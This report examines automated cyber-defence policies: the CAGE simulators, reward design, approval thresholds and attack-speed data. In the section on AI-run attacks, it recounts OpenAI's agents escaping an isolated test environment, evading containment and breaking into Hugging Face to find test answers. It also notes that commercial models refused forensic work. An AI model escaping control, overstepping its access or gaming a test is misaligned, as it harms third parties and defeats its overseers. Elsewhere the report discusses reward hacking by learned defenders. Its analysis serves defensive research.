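# Robustness of learned policies for automated cyber-defence that act without human review

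## What an automated network defender observes, decides and does

Automated cyber defence is the use of software to fight intruders on a computer network without a person approving each action. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for systems that respond to intrusions as well as detect them.

The defender is the program that protects the network, and the attacker is the person or program breaking into it. A response action is anything the defender does to the network, such as isolating a computer, killing a process, rebuilding a machine from a clean copy or planting a decoy service. The policy is the rule that determines the defender's next action from what the defender has observed. Engineers can write a policy by hand or train one, and a trained policy is called a learned policy.

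A robust policy gives acceptable results under changed conditions, such as a network with more machines than the one it trained on, and under deliberate attack by someone who has studied how it behaves. A policy can handle one and still fail at the other. Intrusions can move between machines in minutes, which leaves little time to ask a human for permission. Nearly all the evidence about defenders that act alone comes from simulators and small test networks. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) report in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that they know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training method used in most of the research.

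### From foothold to critical server

Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) built a simulated factory network for CAGE 2, the second in a series of public competitions, and describe an intrusion on it in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. Firewalls divide the network into three subnets: ordinary workstations, the servers that support them, and the operational machines on which the factory depends. The attacker starts with root access (full control) on one workstation and tries to disrupt the operational server. It finds the machines on a subnet, identifies the services running on one of them, exploits a weakness in a service and raises its privileges to root. It repeats these steps on other machines until it has root access on the operational server, then stops the service there.

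The defender may not see the first break-in; the CAGE 2 challenge, for example, starts after it. In CAGE 4, a later and larger challenge, the attacker can also gain control of a machine when a simulated employee falls for a phishing email, according to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025). The defender cannot remove the attacker's original foothold in either challenge.

An attacker's scan may give the defender its first evidence of an attack. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) reports that in CAGE 4 an aggressive scan takes one time step and raises an alert 75% of the time, while a stealthy scan takes three steps and raises an alert 25% of the time. Some alerts are false. The defender can analyse the suspect machine, which takes time but doesn't disrupt users, or start a decoy, a fake service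 that the attacker's exploit fails against. In CAGE 2, setting up a decoy takes one step, and the attacker usually needs at least two to recognise it. Decoys are less effective in CAGE 4, where the attacker has an action that tests for them.

A successful exploit usually gives the attacker an ordinary user's rights on the machine. The defender can then use Remove, the less disruptive remedy, which kills the malicious process. Once the attacker has root, Remove fails and only Restore works. Restore returns the machine to an earlier clean state, but users lose its services in the meantime. In CAGE 4, Restore takes five steps, compared with three for Remove. A CAGE 4 defender can also block traffic between parts of the network, which blocks employees' traffic as well as the attacker's.

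A response can harm users just as much on a healthy machine as on an infected one, and mistakes are common. Singh and colleagues trained one team of simulated defenders by a standard method, and it made about 28 recoveries per episode on clean machines and about 10 on infected ones. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) also points out that researchers have done little to establish whether the defenders' available actions would work in a real security team, or whether they are the ones worth automating.

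### Playbooks, learned policies and language models

Security teams already let software respond to alerts by itself. A playbook is a hand-written rule that triggers a fixed response to a given alert. For example, it might isolate a workstation when a known malware signature turns up there. Rice and colleagues report that playbooks in production isolate and rebuild machines without human involvement. A team can read a playbook and predict what it will do, but the playbook covers only what its author foresaw. Vyas and colleagues call existing automation fixed-purpose and hard-coded and say that modern attacks easily get past it, though this is their judgement as reviewers, not a measured failure rate.

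In reinforcement learning, the defender learns from a score instead of following hand-written rules. It plays through thousands or millions of simulated intrusions and receives a numerical reward at every step. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The usual algorithm in this field is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can shift the policy. The strategy is not specified in advance, and different training runs find different ones. Three of the best CAGE 2 entries had similar scores, but Kiely and colleagues found that one relied on analysing machines and removing the attacker early, while the other two relied on different mixtures of decoys.

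Learned policies of this kind are at the research stage. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2023), Lohn, Knack and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. Oesch and colleagues wrote a year later that practitioners still did not use such agents, and in 2026 Rice and colleagues said the same of reinforcement learning in particular.

A language-model agent reads a text description of the situation and writes its next action, so it can start work without training on the network it defends. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* placed such agents among the CAGE 4 defenders. This evidence also comes from a simulator, so language-model defenders, like the learned policies, are still at the research stage. They face a further risk because an attacker may have written some of the text they read.

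### The decision problem

Reinforcement learning needs a precise statement of the problem, and the standard one is the Markov decision process. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of mistakes in this research, define it by five parts:

- $S$, the set of states. A state is everything true of the network at one moment, including where the attacker is.
- $A$, the set of actions open to the defender.
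- $T$, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action.
- $R$, the reward function, which returns a number $r_t$ at each step $t$.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

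The expectation averages over every source of chance, including the policy's own random choices. McFadden and colleagues use a discount of 0.99 in their network-defence experiments. At that value, a penalty 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its size, so the defender still benefits from preventing disruptions far ahead.

This definition does not represent the attacker separately. A fixed attacker, meaning a scripted one that does not change its behaviour in response to the defender's policy, is part of $T$. If the attacker changes its methods, $T$ changes too, and the defender then faces a different problem from the one its policy was made to solve. Much of the difficulty of making policies robust comes from this change in $T$.

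The definition also assumes that the defender can read the state, which it cannot do on a real network. An intruder using a stolen password may look exactly like the employee it belongs to. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) model this problem for CAGE 2 in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*. In their model, each machine has one of five hidden intrusion states: unknown to the attacker, known, scanned, compromised, or under root control. The defender receives only an activity signal, which depends on the attacker's last action, the number of ordinary clients using the network, and noise, so a burst of activity may come from a break-in or from heavy ordinary use.

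This turns the problem into a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds a set of possible observations and a function that produces an observation $o_t$ from the hidden state. The latest observation is no longer enough to act on. What the defender needs is a belief, the probability of each state given the whole history of its observations and actions. The belief follows from Bayes' rule:

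$$b_t(s)\;\propto\;P(o_t\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s\mid s',a_{t-1})\,b_{t-1}(s')$$

The sum predicts how the network's state has changed since the last step, and the first factor weights each possible state by how well it explains the new observation. Exact calculation is infeasible even on a small network, since 13 machines with five possible intrusion states each give about 1.2 billion combinations. Hammar and colleagues instead track a sample of possible states. Learned policies usually use a cruder memory, but it still helps. When Singh and colleagues added a record of past alerts to their CAGE 4 defenders, the reward improved by 12%, and adding a record of malicious files found on each machine improved it by a further 42%.

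Accounts differ on how much the simulators hide from the defender. Oesch and colleagues say that the CAGE 2 defender observes every attacker action by default. McFadden and colleagues, describing a newer version, say that 5% of exploits do not show up at once. In both accounts, the defender detects far more than Oesch and colleagues thought realistic. Their realistic detection rates were 50% for a new user account, 15% for a new process and 5% for a new session.

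### The simulators and two reference defenders

Researchers cannot train a defender on a live network because they need to attack, wreck and reset the network many times. Passively watching a live network is not enough either. Hammar and colleagues proved for their model of CAGE 2 that observations alone cannot establish what effect a defender's actions have; this requires knowing the model or running controlled experiments. Researchers therefore use simulated networks, in which program code tracks the state of each machine, or emulated ones, which run actual software on virtual machines. CAGE 2 and CAGE 4 are simulations that run on the CybORG simulator.

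In CAGE 2, one defender protects a network of 13 hosts, or machines. Five are in the user subnet. The second subnet contains three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the operational subnet contains four hosts, including the critical operational server. The defender chooses among 145 actions. It observes a string of 52 bits, four for each host, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026). Episodes in the competition lasted 30, 50 or 100 steps. Of the two scripted attackers, B-line knows the network in advance and takes the shortest route to the operational server, while Meander has no prior knowledge and tries to take over every host in a subnet before moving on. The organisers added a third opponent that does nothing, to check that a defender leaves the network alone when there is no attack.

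MiniCAGE is a fast rewrite of CAGE 2. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) measured a speed-up of nearly 1,000 times when many copies run in parallel. To check that the two versions behave alike, they ran three simple defenders against both attackers for 500 episodes per pairing, and the total rewards had a correlation of 1.00. None of the three was a learned policy, so the check is weaker for defenders that have learned to exploit quirks in the original. Emerson and colleagues found such quirks in CAGE 2, where only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the reward penalty and some break-ins never appeared in the defender's observations.

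CAGE 4 resembles a large organisation more closely. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) describes its layout as two deployed networks with two security zones each, a headquarters with three zones, and a contractor network in which the attacker always keeps a foothold. Each of the four deployed zones has its own defender, and a fifth defender covers the whole headquarters. The simulator generates a new network of 32 to 128 hosts for each episode. An episode runs for 500 steps and passes through three mission phases, which change the permitted traffic and the penalty for each failure. Analysing a host or placing a decoy takes two steps, Remove takes three, and Restore takes five.

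The reward in CAGE 4 depends largely on whether simulated employees can do their jobs. The team loses between 1 and 3 points when an employee tries and fails to use a service, and 10 points when an attack on the critical operational service succeeds in the second or third phase. All five defenders receive the same reward, but each observes only its own part of the network, so a defender can lose points for a failure it could not observe. The standard attacker chooses its moves from a fixed table of probabilities. For example, when it has root on a host and has not yet explored that host's subnet, it explores the subnet half the time, attacks the critical service a quarter of the time, and attacks other services a quarter of the time.

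Two CAGE 4 defenders have public code and trained weights, and later studies use them as reference points. One, known as KEEP, comes from *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025). It treats the network as a graph and uses a neural network to summarise each host together with its neighbours, so one policy can run on networks of different sizes. Five separately trained policies guard the five areas and exchange eight-bit messages about which subnets are compromised.

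In H-MARL Expert, by Singh and colleagues, a fixed expert rule picks a Recover sub-policy when any host shows signs of compromise and an Investigate sub-policy otherwise. PPO trains only the sub-policies, which choose the host and the exact action.

### Three steps of an episode

The rewards in CAGE 2 and MiniCAGE are penalties, and the best possible score is zero. At each step the defender loses 0.1 for every workstation under the attacker's root control (the original foothold is exempt), 1 for every server under root control, 1 if it used Restore, and 10 if the attacker disrupted the operational server.

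The episode below is invented but follows MiniCAGE's rules. The attacker already has root on one extra workstation and has just scanned an enterprise server. In MiniCAGE, the defender sees the server as four bits. The first two show recent activity (00 none, 10 scan, 11 exploit) and the last two show the attacker's access (00 none, 10 unknown, 01 user, 11 root). A separate number records whether anyone scanned the host just now (2), earlier (1) or never (0). Both sides choose their actions from the same starting state, and the attacker's action takes effect first.

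| Step | Observation of the server | Defender's action | Attacker's action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bits 1000, scan record 2 | Place a decoy on the server | Exploits a real service and gains user access; the exploit is one of the 5% that do not show | −0.1 |
| 2 | Bits 0000, scan record 1 | Analyse the server | Escalates to root | −1.1 |
| 3 | Access bits 11 | Restore the server, which also wipes the decoy | Searches for hosts in the next subnet | −1.1 |

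The three rewards add up to −2.3, or about −2.27 with a discount of 0.99. At step 2 the bits are clean and the old scan is the only reason for suspicion, so the choice of action depends on how likely the defender thinks it is that the server is compromised. Restoring immediately loses 1 point whether or not the server is compromised. Analysing first loses nothing if the server is clean and 2 points if it is compromised, one for the delay and one for the Restore that follows. Ignoring discounting and the attacker's later actions, an immediate Restore is better when the probability of compromise is above one half, and at that threshold half of such restores would be of a healthy server.

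### Where a person fits in

There are three levels of human involvement in such a decision. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before the defender takes it. With a human on the loop, the defender acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse its actions. With humans out of the loop, no person is involved while the defender acts. The defenders in CAGE 2 and CAGE 4 run this way.

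In the example, a human in the loop would have to approve the Restore at step 3. With each step spent waiting, the defender would lose another point for the server alone, and the attacker could move towards the operational subnet. A human on the loop would avoid that delay but would have to notice a mistaken Restore after it had begun. The experts whom Lohn and colleagues interviewed wanted operators to be able to redirect or shut down the system, and wanted the system to give them enough current information to know when they should. A human on the loop depends on both. Some actions are also easier to undo than others. A supervisor can lift a firewall block but cannot give users back the working time they lost during a needless Restore.

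## How fast attacks move, and when waiting for approval costs more than acting

The harm from waiting for approval depends mainly on how fast the attack spreads, and the evidence on this comes from real incidents instead of simulators.

### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. The Slammer worm began infecting machines running Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. An announcement of the same analysis, NANOG's *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003), reports at least 75,000 infected machines. The worm's scanning peaked about three minutes after its release,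 at over 55 million addresses per second.

Doubling time sets the deadline for containment. If a worm starts on one machine and doubles every $T_d$ seconds, it reaches $N$ machines after

$$t = T_d \log_2 N$$

Defenders would have had 56 seconds to detect the Slammer worm, decide what to do and block it before it infected more than 100 machines. Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled every 37 minutes, so they would have had about four hours to hold it to the same limit. During a ten-minute wait for approval, Code Red would have grown by about 21%, but Slammer would have infected nearly every vulnerable machine. Paxson, Savage and colleagues concluded that Slammer spread too fast for any human response.

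Bradner (2003) recalls a 2002 paper in which Staniford, Paxson and Weaver argued that a worm could take over the internet in as little as 15 minutes and that defenders would struggle to react in time. Readers were sceptical until the Slammer worm appeared.

Slammer is an extreme case, though, because it did nothing but spread to any vulnerable machine it could find. An intruder who wants to steal secrets or demand a ransom has to explore the network first, which usually takes longer.

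### Breakout and hand-off times

Criminal intruders are slower than Slammer, but many still move within minutes. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the period between an attacker's first access and its move to another system. For financially motivated intrusions, the average fell from about 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attacker began copying data out within four minutes. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) describes a later case in which attackers were stealing data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

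Isolating the first compromised machine contains an intrusion only if it happens before the attacker moves to another. Detection, the decision to isolate and the isolation must therefore all happen within the breakout time.

Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then pass the access to a second group, which may deploy ransomware. Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business, found that the median time from first access to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection, so the hand-off is almost immediate.

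The second group can take much longer than 22 seconds to start work. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in one 2025 case, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. A defender that needed ten minutes to get approval could still have isolated the machine in time. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

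Neither company drew a random sample of intrusions. Mandiant's figures come from more than 500,000 hours of its own investigations, and organisations tend to call in investigators after their defences have failed, so attacks stopped early are probably under-represented. CrowdStrike's figures come from what its own threat hunters and analysts observed. Its announcement gives an average but not the number of intrusions or the spread, so readers cannot tell how many attackers break out within, say, ten minutes.

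Changes in method also make trends harder to read. Until August 2026, CrowdStrike's threat-hunting report counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard. That month's edition added automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026).

Both companies sell products or services for responding faster, so they have a reason to lead with their most alarming numbers. The measurements may still be accurate, but the record times are a poor guide to how fast a typical intrusion moves.

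### Attacks run by AI agents

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which attackers used its Claude models against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the attackers. It estimated that the AI agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per target. At its busiest, the agent made several requests per second. It also reported stolen credentials that didn't work, so the attackers still had to check its results.

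In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any person directing them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and the agents got out of the isolated test environment and into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces a summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of 163 an hour. The agents took 7,677 actions on the busiest day, 11 July, or about five a minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

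Some human criminals break out in seconds, so these agents were not unusually fast. The larger change was the number of things they could try. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. However, the agents replaced failed attempts quickly and left far more evidence for the defenders to sort through. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face describing the successful path as hidden in the noise of thousands of failed ones.

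It is less clear how much of the fall in breakout times is due to AI. CrowdStrike links the two, but its announcement doesn't give separate times for intrusions with and without AI. Kutscher attributes the 22-second hand-off to criminals installing each other's malware in advance, and writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. The 2026 intrusion shows what agents can now do, but we can't tell from one incident how common such attacks are.

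### How long people took to respond

The Hugging Face case is unusually well documented on both sides. These are the main dates from OpenAI's report, with noze's account of the final cut-off.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about the agents' network activity. On-call staff link it to the test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, and takes it offline. |
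| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after blocking the route the agents had used. |
| 8 July | Agents find another route to the internet. |
| 11 July | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's systems. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the attacker's access. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate. |
| 20 July | OpenAI begins containment and connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. |

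Hugging Face took about two days to cut off the agents, and by then they had held administrative access for many hours. OpenAI took eleven days to notice that its agents had reached the internet again, and roughly another day to start containing them. Little of either delay came from waiting for approval of particular actions. At Hugging Face, several security tools raised signals during the attack, but noze reports that nothing combined them or raised their severity enough. The intrusion also ran over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

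On 27 June, by contrast, people looked at an alert promptly but made the wrong call. Pausing a test would have done OpenAI very little harm, but it might not have prevented the later intrusion. A quick response does little lasting good if the attacker can try another way, and after OpenAI contained the agents on 5 July, they found a new route within three days.

Hugging Face used language-model agents to reconstruct the attack in hours, which it says would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out, so the company switched to a model it could run on its own machines. Similar safeguards could block an automated defender that relies on a hosted language model in the middle of an intrusion.

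Delays elsewhere are often longer. Help Net Security reports that in 2025 organisations took about nine days to discover an intrusion themselves, and a median of 25 days to learn of one from an outsider. *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin* (Saxton, 2026) discusses an attack from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report in which an intruder with a stolen login token gained full administrative control in three hours. Saxton contrasts this with the weeks that government bodies can take to deploy a new detection rule, partly because a change board has to approve it. This is one practitioner's account, and approving a rule is different from approving a response to a live alert.

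None of these figures isolates the time an analyst takes to approve a response after an alert appears. Letting an automated defender act without approval removes only that part of the delay. Saving ten minutes on approval will rarely matter if an organisation takes nine days to notice an intruder, but if it detects the intruder within seconds, those ten minutes may be most of the time it has to respond.

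### The threshold for acting unasked

Suppose an alert arrives and the defender can act at once or ask a person first. Let $p$ be the probability that the alert reflects a real attack. Let $C$ be the loss from a mistaken response, including the disruption until someone reverses it, and let $L$ be the extra loss from waiting if the attack is real. Assume for now that the person always decides correctly and that acting at once prevents all of $L$.

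If the defender acts at once, it pays $C$ when the alert is false, so the expected cost is $(1-p)C$. If it waits, it pays $L$ when the attack is real, so the expected cost is $pL$. The disruption from responding to a real attack is the same either way, because the person would have approved the response, and it drops out of the comparison. Acting is cheaper when

$$(1-p)C < pL, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

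For example, suppose that isolating one team's file server by mistake costs \$20,000 and that waiting during a real attack costs \$500,000. The threshold is 20,000/520,000, or 3.8%, so the defender should isolate the server even if the alert is very probably false. If the response is instead to shut down a company's whole ordering system, which costs \$400,000 if there is no attack, the threshold rises to 44%. In the simulated episode described earlier, the choice between restoring a server at once and analysing it first had a threshold of one half because $C$ and $L$ were equal.

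$L$ depends on how long approval takes. This example assumes that the \$500,000 loss occurs only if the attacker breaks out while the defender is waiting, and that breakout times follow an exponential distribution with CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes as its mean. If approval takes 30 minutes, the attacker has a 64% chance of breaking out first, $L$ is about \$322,000, and the threshold for isolating the file server is 5.8%. If approval takes one minute, the chance falls to 3.4%, $L$ falls to about \$17,000, and the threshold rises to 54%. An organisation with analysts on duty all night therefore has less reason to let software act alone than one without night staff.

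Relaxing the assumptions about responses and reviewers moves the threshold in opposite directions. Responses sometimes fail, and if isolation stops only half of real attacks, the benefit of acting early is $L/2$ and the file-server threshold roughly doubles, to 7.4%. Reviewers also make mistakes, as the decision of 27 June showed, and every real attack they dismiss adds to the expected loss from waiting, which lowers the threshold.

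### False alarms and base rates

Whether a detector is accurate enough to act on depends partly on the base rate, the share of all events that are attacks. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events, and one event in 10,000 is an attack. A million events then include 100 attacks, of which the detector flags 99, and 999,900 harmless events, of which it flags 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are real, so $p$ is about 1%, which is too low to justify even isolating the file server.

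Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% leaves about 1,000 false alarms and 99 real ones, which raises $p$ to about 9%. Catching every attack instead of 99% of them would hardly change $p$, because nearly all the alerts come from harmless events.

A second source of evidence can help much more. If two detectors like the first one make their errors independently and both flag the same event, $p$ rises to about 49%.

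| Evidence | Probability of a real attack | Isolate the file server (threshold 3.8%) | Shut down the ordering system (threshold 44%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, 1% false alarms | 1% | Ask first | Ask first |
| One detector, 0.1% false alarms | 9% | Act | Ask first |
| Two independent detectors, 1% false alarms each | 49% | Act | Act |

This arithmetic explains Hugging Face's difficulty. An automated defender that reacted to each weak signal separately would have been acting on the low probability in the first row, while one that combined the signals might have had good reason to act. But the gain from combining signals depends on their errors being independent, and two detectors that read the same log will often make the same mistake. An attacker who knows the thresholds can also trigger false alarms on purpose, so that the defender's own response does the damage.

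The rule can permit many mistakes. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, ten out of every eleven isolations would hit a healthy server. Over a million events, these mistaken isolations would cost about \$20 million, while prompt responses to real attacks would save about \$50 million, so isolating immediately would still save money overall. This calculation treats each mistake as a separate \$20,000 loss. If many false alarms arrived on the same afternoon, the defender could isolate most of the company's servers at once, and the damage would be far greater than the sum of the individual losses. A threshold therefore cannot safely authorize action without limits on how many machines the defender may act on and how often.

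### Slow intrusions, prevention and urgent actions

Mandiant's data also support a strong objection to automation. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a network before being detected, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. For espionage it was 122 days. When an intruder plans to stay for months, waiting ten minutes for a person's approval does almost no harm, and isolating systems hastily could warn the intruder before the team has found all the footholds.

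Dwell time, however, measures how long detection took, not how fast the attacker moved. An intruder can break out to other machines in half an hour and then stay hidden for two weeks. An alert at first entry may leave only minutes to contain the attack on one machine. By the time an organisation finds an intruder who has been inside for two weeks, that chance has usually gone, and working out where the intruder has been is more urgent than isolating any one machine. Mandiant warns that apparently minor alerts can very quickly turn into major compromises, so a fast automatic response helps most with early alerts.

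Prevention may do more than a fast response in either situation. Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from basic human and systemic failures. At Hugging Face, one misconfigured shared account gave the agents administrative access to several clusters at once. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) makes the same argument about OpenAI's side of the incident, where agents in supposedly isolated environments could all reach one shared service with network access. OpenAI lists restricted permissions, separation between systems and strong authentication among the measures that remain as vital as ever.

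Prevention also changes the threshold. If an intruder on one machine can reach little else, $L$ is smaller and fewer automatic responses are worth the risk of a mistake. But even prompt patching would have come too late in many cases in 2025, when Mandiant estimates that attackers exploited software flaws on average seven days before a fix was available. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that groups linked to China were exploiting critical flaws within 24 hours of a public demonstration. Some attackers will get in, so an organisation still needs a way to contain them.

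Even in a fast attack, only some responses are urgent. Isolating a machine or cancelling a stolen login can stop the attack from spreading, and each minute of delay may matter. Rebuilding a machine is usually much less urgent once it is isolated, because the attacker can no longer use it to reach others. An organisation could let an automated defender isolate machines without approval and still require a person to approve each rebuild.

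Speed is a reason to automate these urgent steps, but a playbook can isolate a machine as quickly as a learned policy. Using a learned policy is justified only if it chooses better, for example by combining weak signals into a more accurate estimate of $p$ or by finding a less disruptive response. Its designers also have to give it $C$ and $L$ in some form, which in reinforcement learning they do through the reward.

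## How the reward shapes the harm a defender will accept

A policy can earn a high reward while damaging the network it protects. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a defender that locks every user's account because its reward is wrong. If the reward only penalises break-ins, this policy scores very well because attackers cannot log in to locked accounts, even though nobody can work. Such a reward in effect sets $C$, the loss from a mistaken response, to zero in the threshold $C/(C+L)$, so locking an account is worthwhile however unlikely an attack is.

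*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) calls this kind of failure reward hacking. The agent maximises its reward without learning a valid defence, and its good score makes the failure hard to notice. McFadden and colleagues' example is only an illustration, but they found that 17 of the 66 papers they reviewed modelled the security problem incorrectly and another six had minor errors. Most of these errors concerned the network's states and transitions rather than the reward. Ten papers left the reward partly undefined, so readers could not check it.

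### Dense and sparse rewards

A dense reward combines many penalties and bonuses and gives the learner feedback at nearly every step. A sparse reward rewards or penalises only the outcome that matters. Designers often choose dense rewards because frequent feedback speeds up learning. CAGE 2 and CAGE 4 both use dense rewards. CAGE 4 also deducts a point for each Restore, a penalty that Rice and colleagues found missing from its published reward tables.

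A dense reward must score very different harms on a single scale. One published reward for Yawning Titan, a simple network simulator, deducts 1 point for restoring a machine, 8 for adding a decoy and 10 for isolating a machine. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) found no clear justification for these values.

An invented example shows how much the exchange rate matters. An attacker can reach a server through a link that employees also use. At the start of each of ten steps, the attacker takes over the server if the link is open. The defender then acts, and the simulator calculates the reward at the end of the step. The dense reward is −3 if the attacker still holds the server, −1 for a Restore and −2 for each step with the link blocked. The sparse reward is +1 for each step in which the attacker never held the server.

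| Strategy | Dense reward | Sparse reward | Sparse reward, checked only at the end of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore the server at every step | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Block the link before the first attack | −20 | 10 | 10 |

Training on the dense reward favours restoring the server over and over. The attacker gets in ten times and may copy data each time, and users lose access to the server ten times. If the designers had set the penalty for blocking at 0.5 instead of 2, blocking would have lost only 5 points in total, and training would have favoured it.

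The sparse reward favours blocking, but a defender can still earn it in full by constantly restoring the server if the simulator checks the server only at the end of each step. The reward also does not account for the employees who need the link, so it would favour blocking even if the block stopped all work, as in the example of the locked accounts.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* recommends sparse rewards tied to the real goal, which it describes as keeping hosts uncompromised while the system still serves its users. A sparse reward that required both would be zero for all three strategies in the table, so the learner would have no reason to prefer one to another. A sparse reward therefore works only if the learner reaches the rewarded outcome often enough during training.

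### Comparing rewards against the true state of the network

Kiely and colleagues judged a policy more effective if it consistently earned a higher reward in CAGE 2. That test cannot compare agents trained on different rewards or expose a fault in the reward itself. Bates and colleagues instead counted compromised machines directly from the simulator's hidden state, both during and at the end of each step, and kept the larger number. If the attacker holds three machines mid-step and the defender cleans one before the end, the score is three, whereas an ordinary reward would reflect only two.

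The comparison used two simulators with scripted attackers. In Yawning Titan, the network was a line of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines. The attacker entered at a fixed point and attacked on 90% of steps, and its attacks never failed. The defender could scan the network or restore a machine, and in an extended version it could also place a decoy. The second simulator, MiniCAGE, used the B-line attacker.

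| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised machine | Not used |
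| Complex dense | −1 per compromised machine, −0.5 per restore, −0.25 per decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents for each combination of settings, which meant 3,750 agents for PPO in Yawning Titan alone, and tested each set over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They repeated much of the work with a deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

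In Yawning Titan with decoys, PPO agents trained on the sparse positive-negative reward averaged 2.0 compromised machines, and those trained on the sparse positive reward averaged 2.7. The two dense rewards gave 6.2 and 6.3. The sparse negative reward did worst, at 10.3, because the attacker rarely takes the whole network once the defender improves, which leaves the agent almost nothing to learn from.

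The sparse rewards also performed better on average with DQN, but not in every setting. When the defender moved first, the dense negative reward resulted in 0.8 compromised machines, compared with 1.3 for sparse positive-negative and 2.1 for sparse positive.

The results for training reliability were mixed. In Yawning Titan, PPO agents' scores fluctuated more than 20 times as much during training with dense rewards as with sparse ones. However, finished runs in Yawning Titan were equally consistent with the sparse positive and dense negative rewards, and those in MiniCAGE were more consistent with the standard dense reward than with either of the leading sparse ones.

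MiniCAGE is the more realistic of the two simulators, and its results are less favourable to sparse rewards. These are the averages for PPO:

| Measure | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines per step | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| The same, in the worst 5% of results | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
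| Privileged access to enterprise hosts, count per episode | 1.3 | 2.7 | 21.8 |
| Restores per episode | 66 | 75 | 86 |
| Restores of user workstations | 63 | 63 | 16 |
| Restores of enterprise hosts | 3 | 5 | 57 |

Agents trained with the standard reward used Restore almost constantly, even though each use lost them a point. One Restore carries the same penalty as leaving a workstation compromised for ten steps, so cleaning a workstation rarely seems worthwhile. Bates and colleagues suggest that this is why the agents used most of their Restores on enterprise hosts. Sparse-reward agents mostly cleaned workstations, which the attacker needs to reach the servers. This kept the attacker further from the servers and disrupted fewer people.

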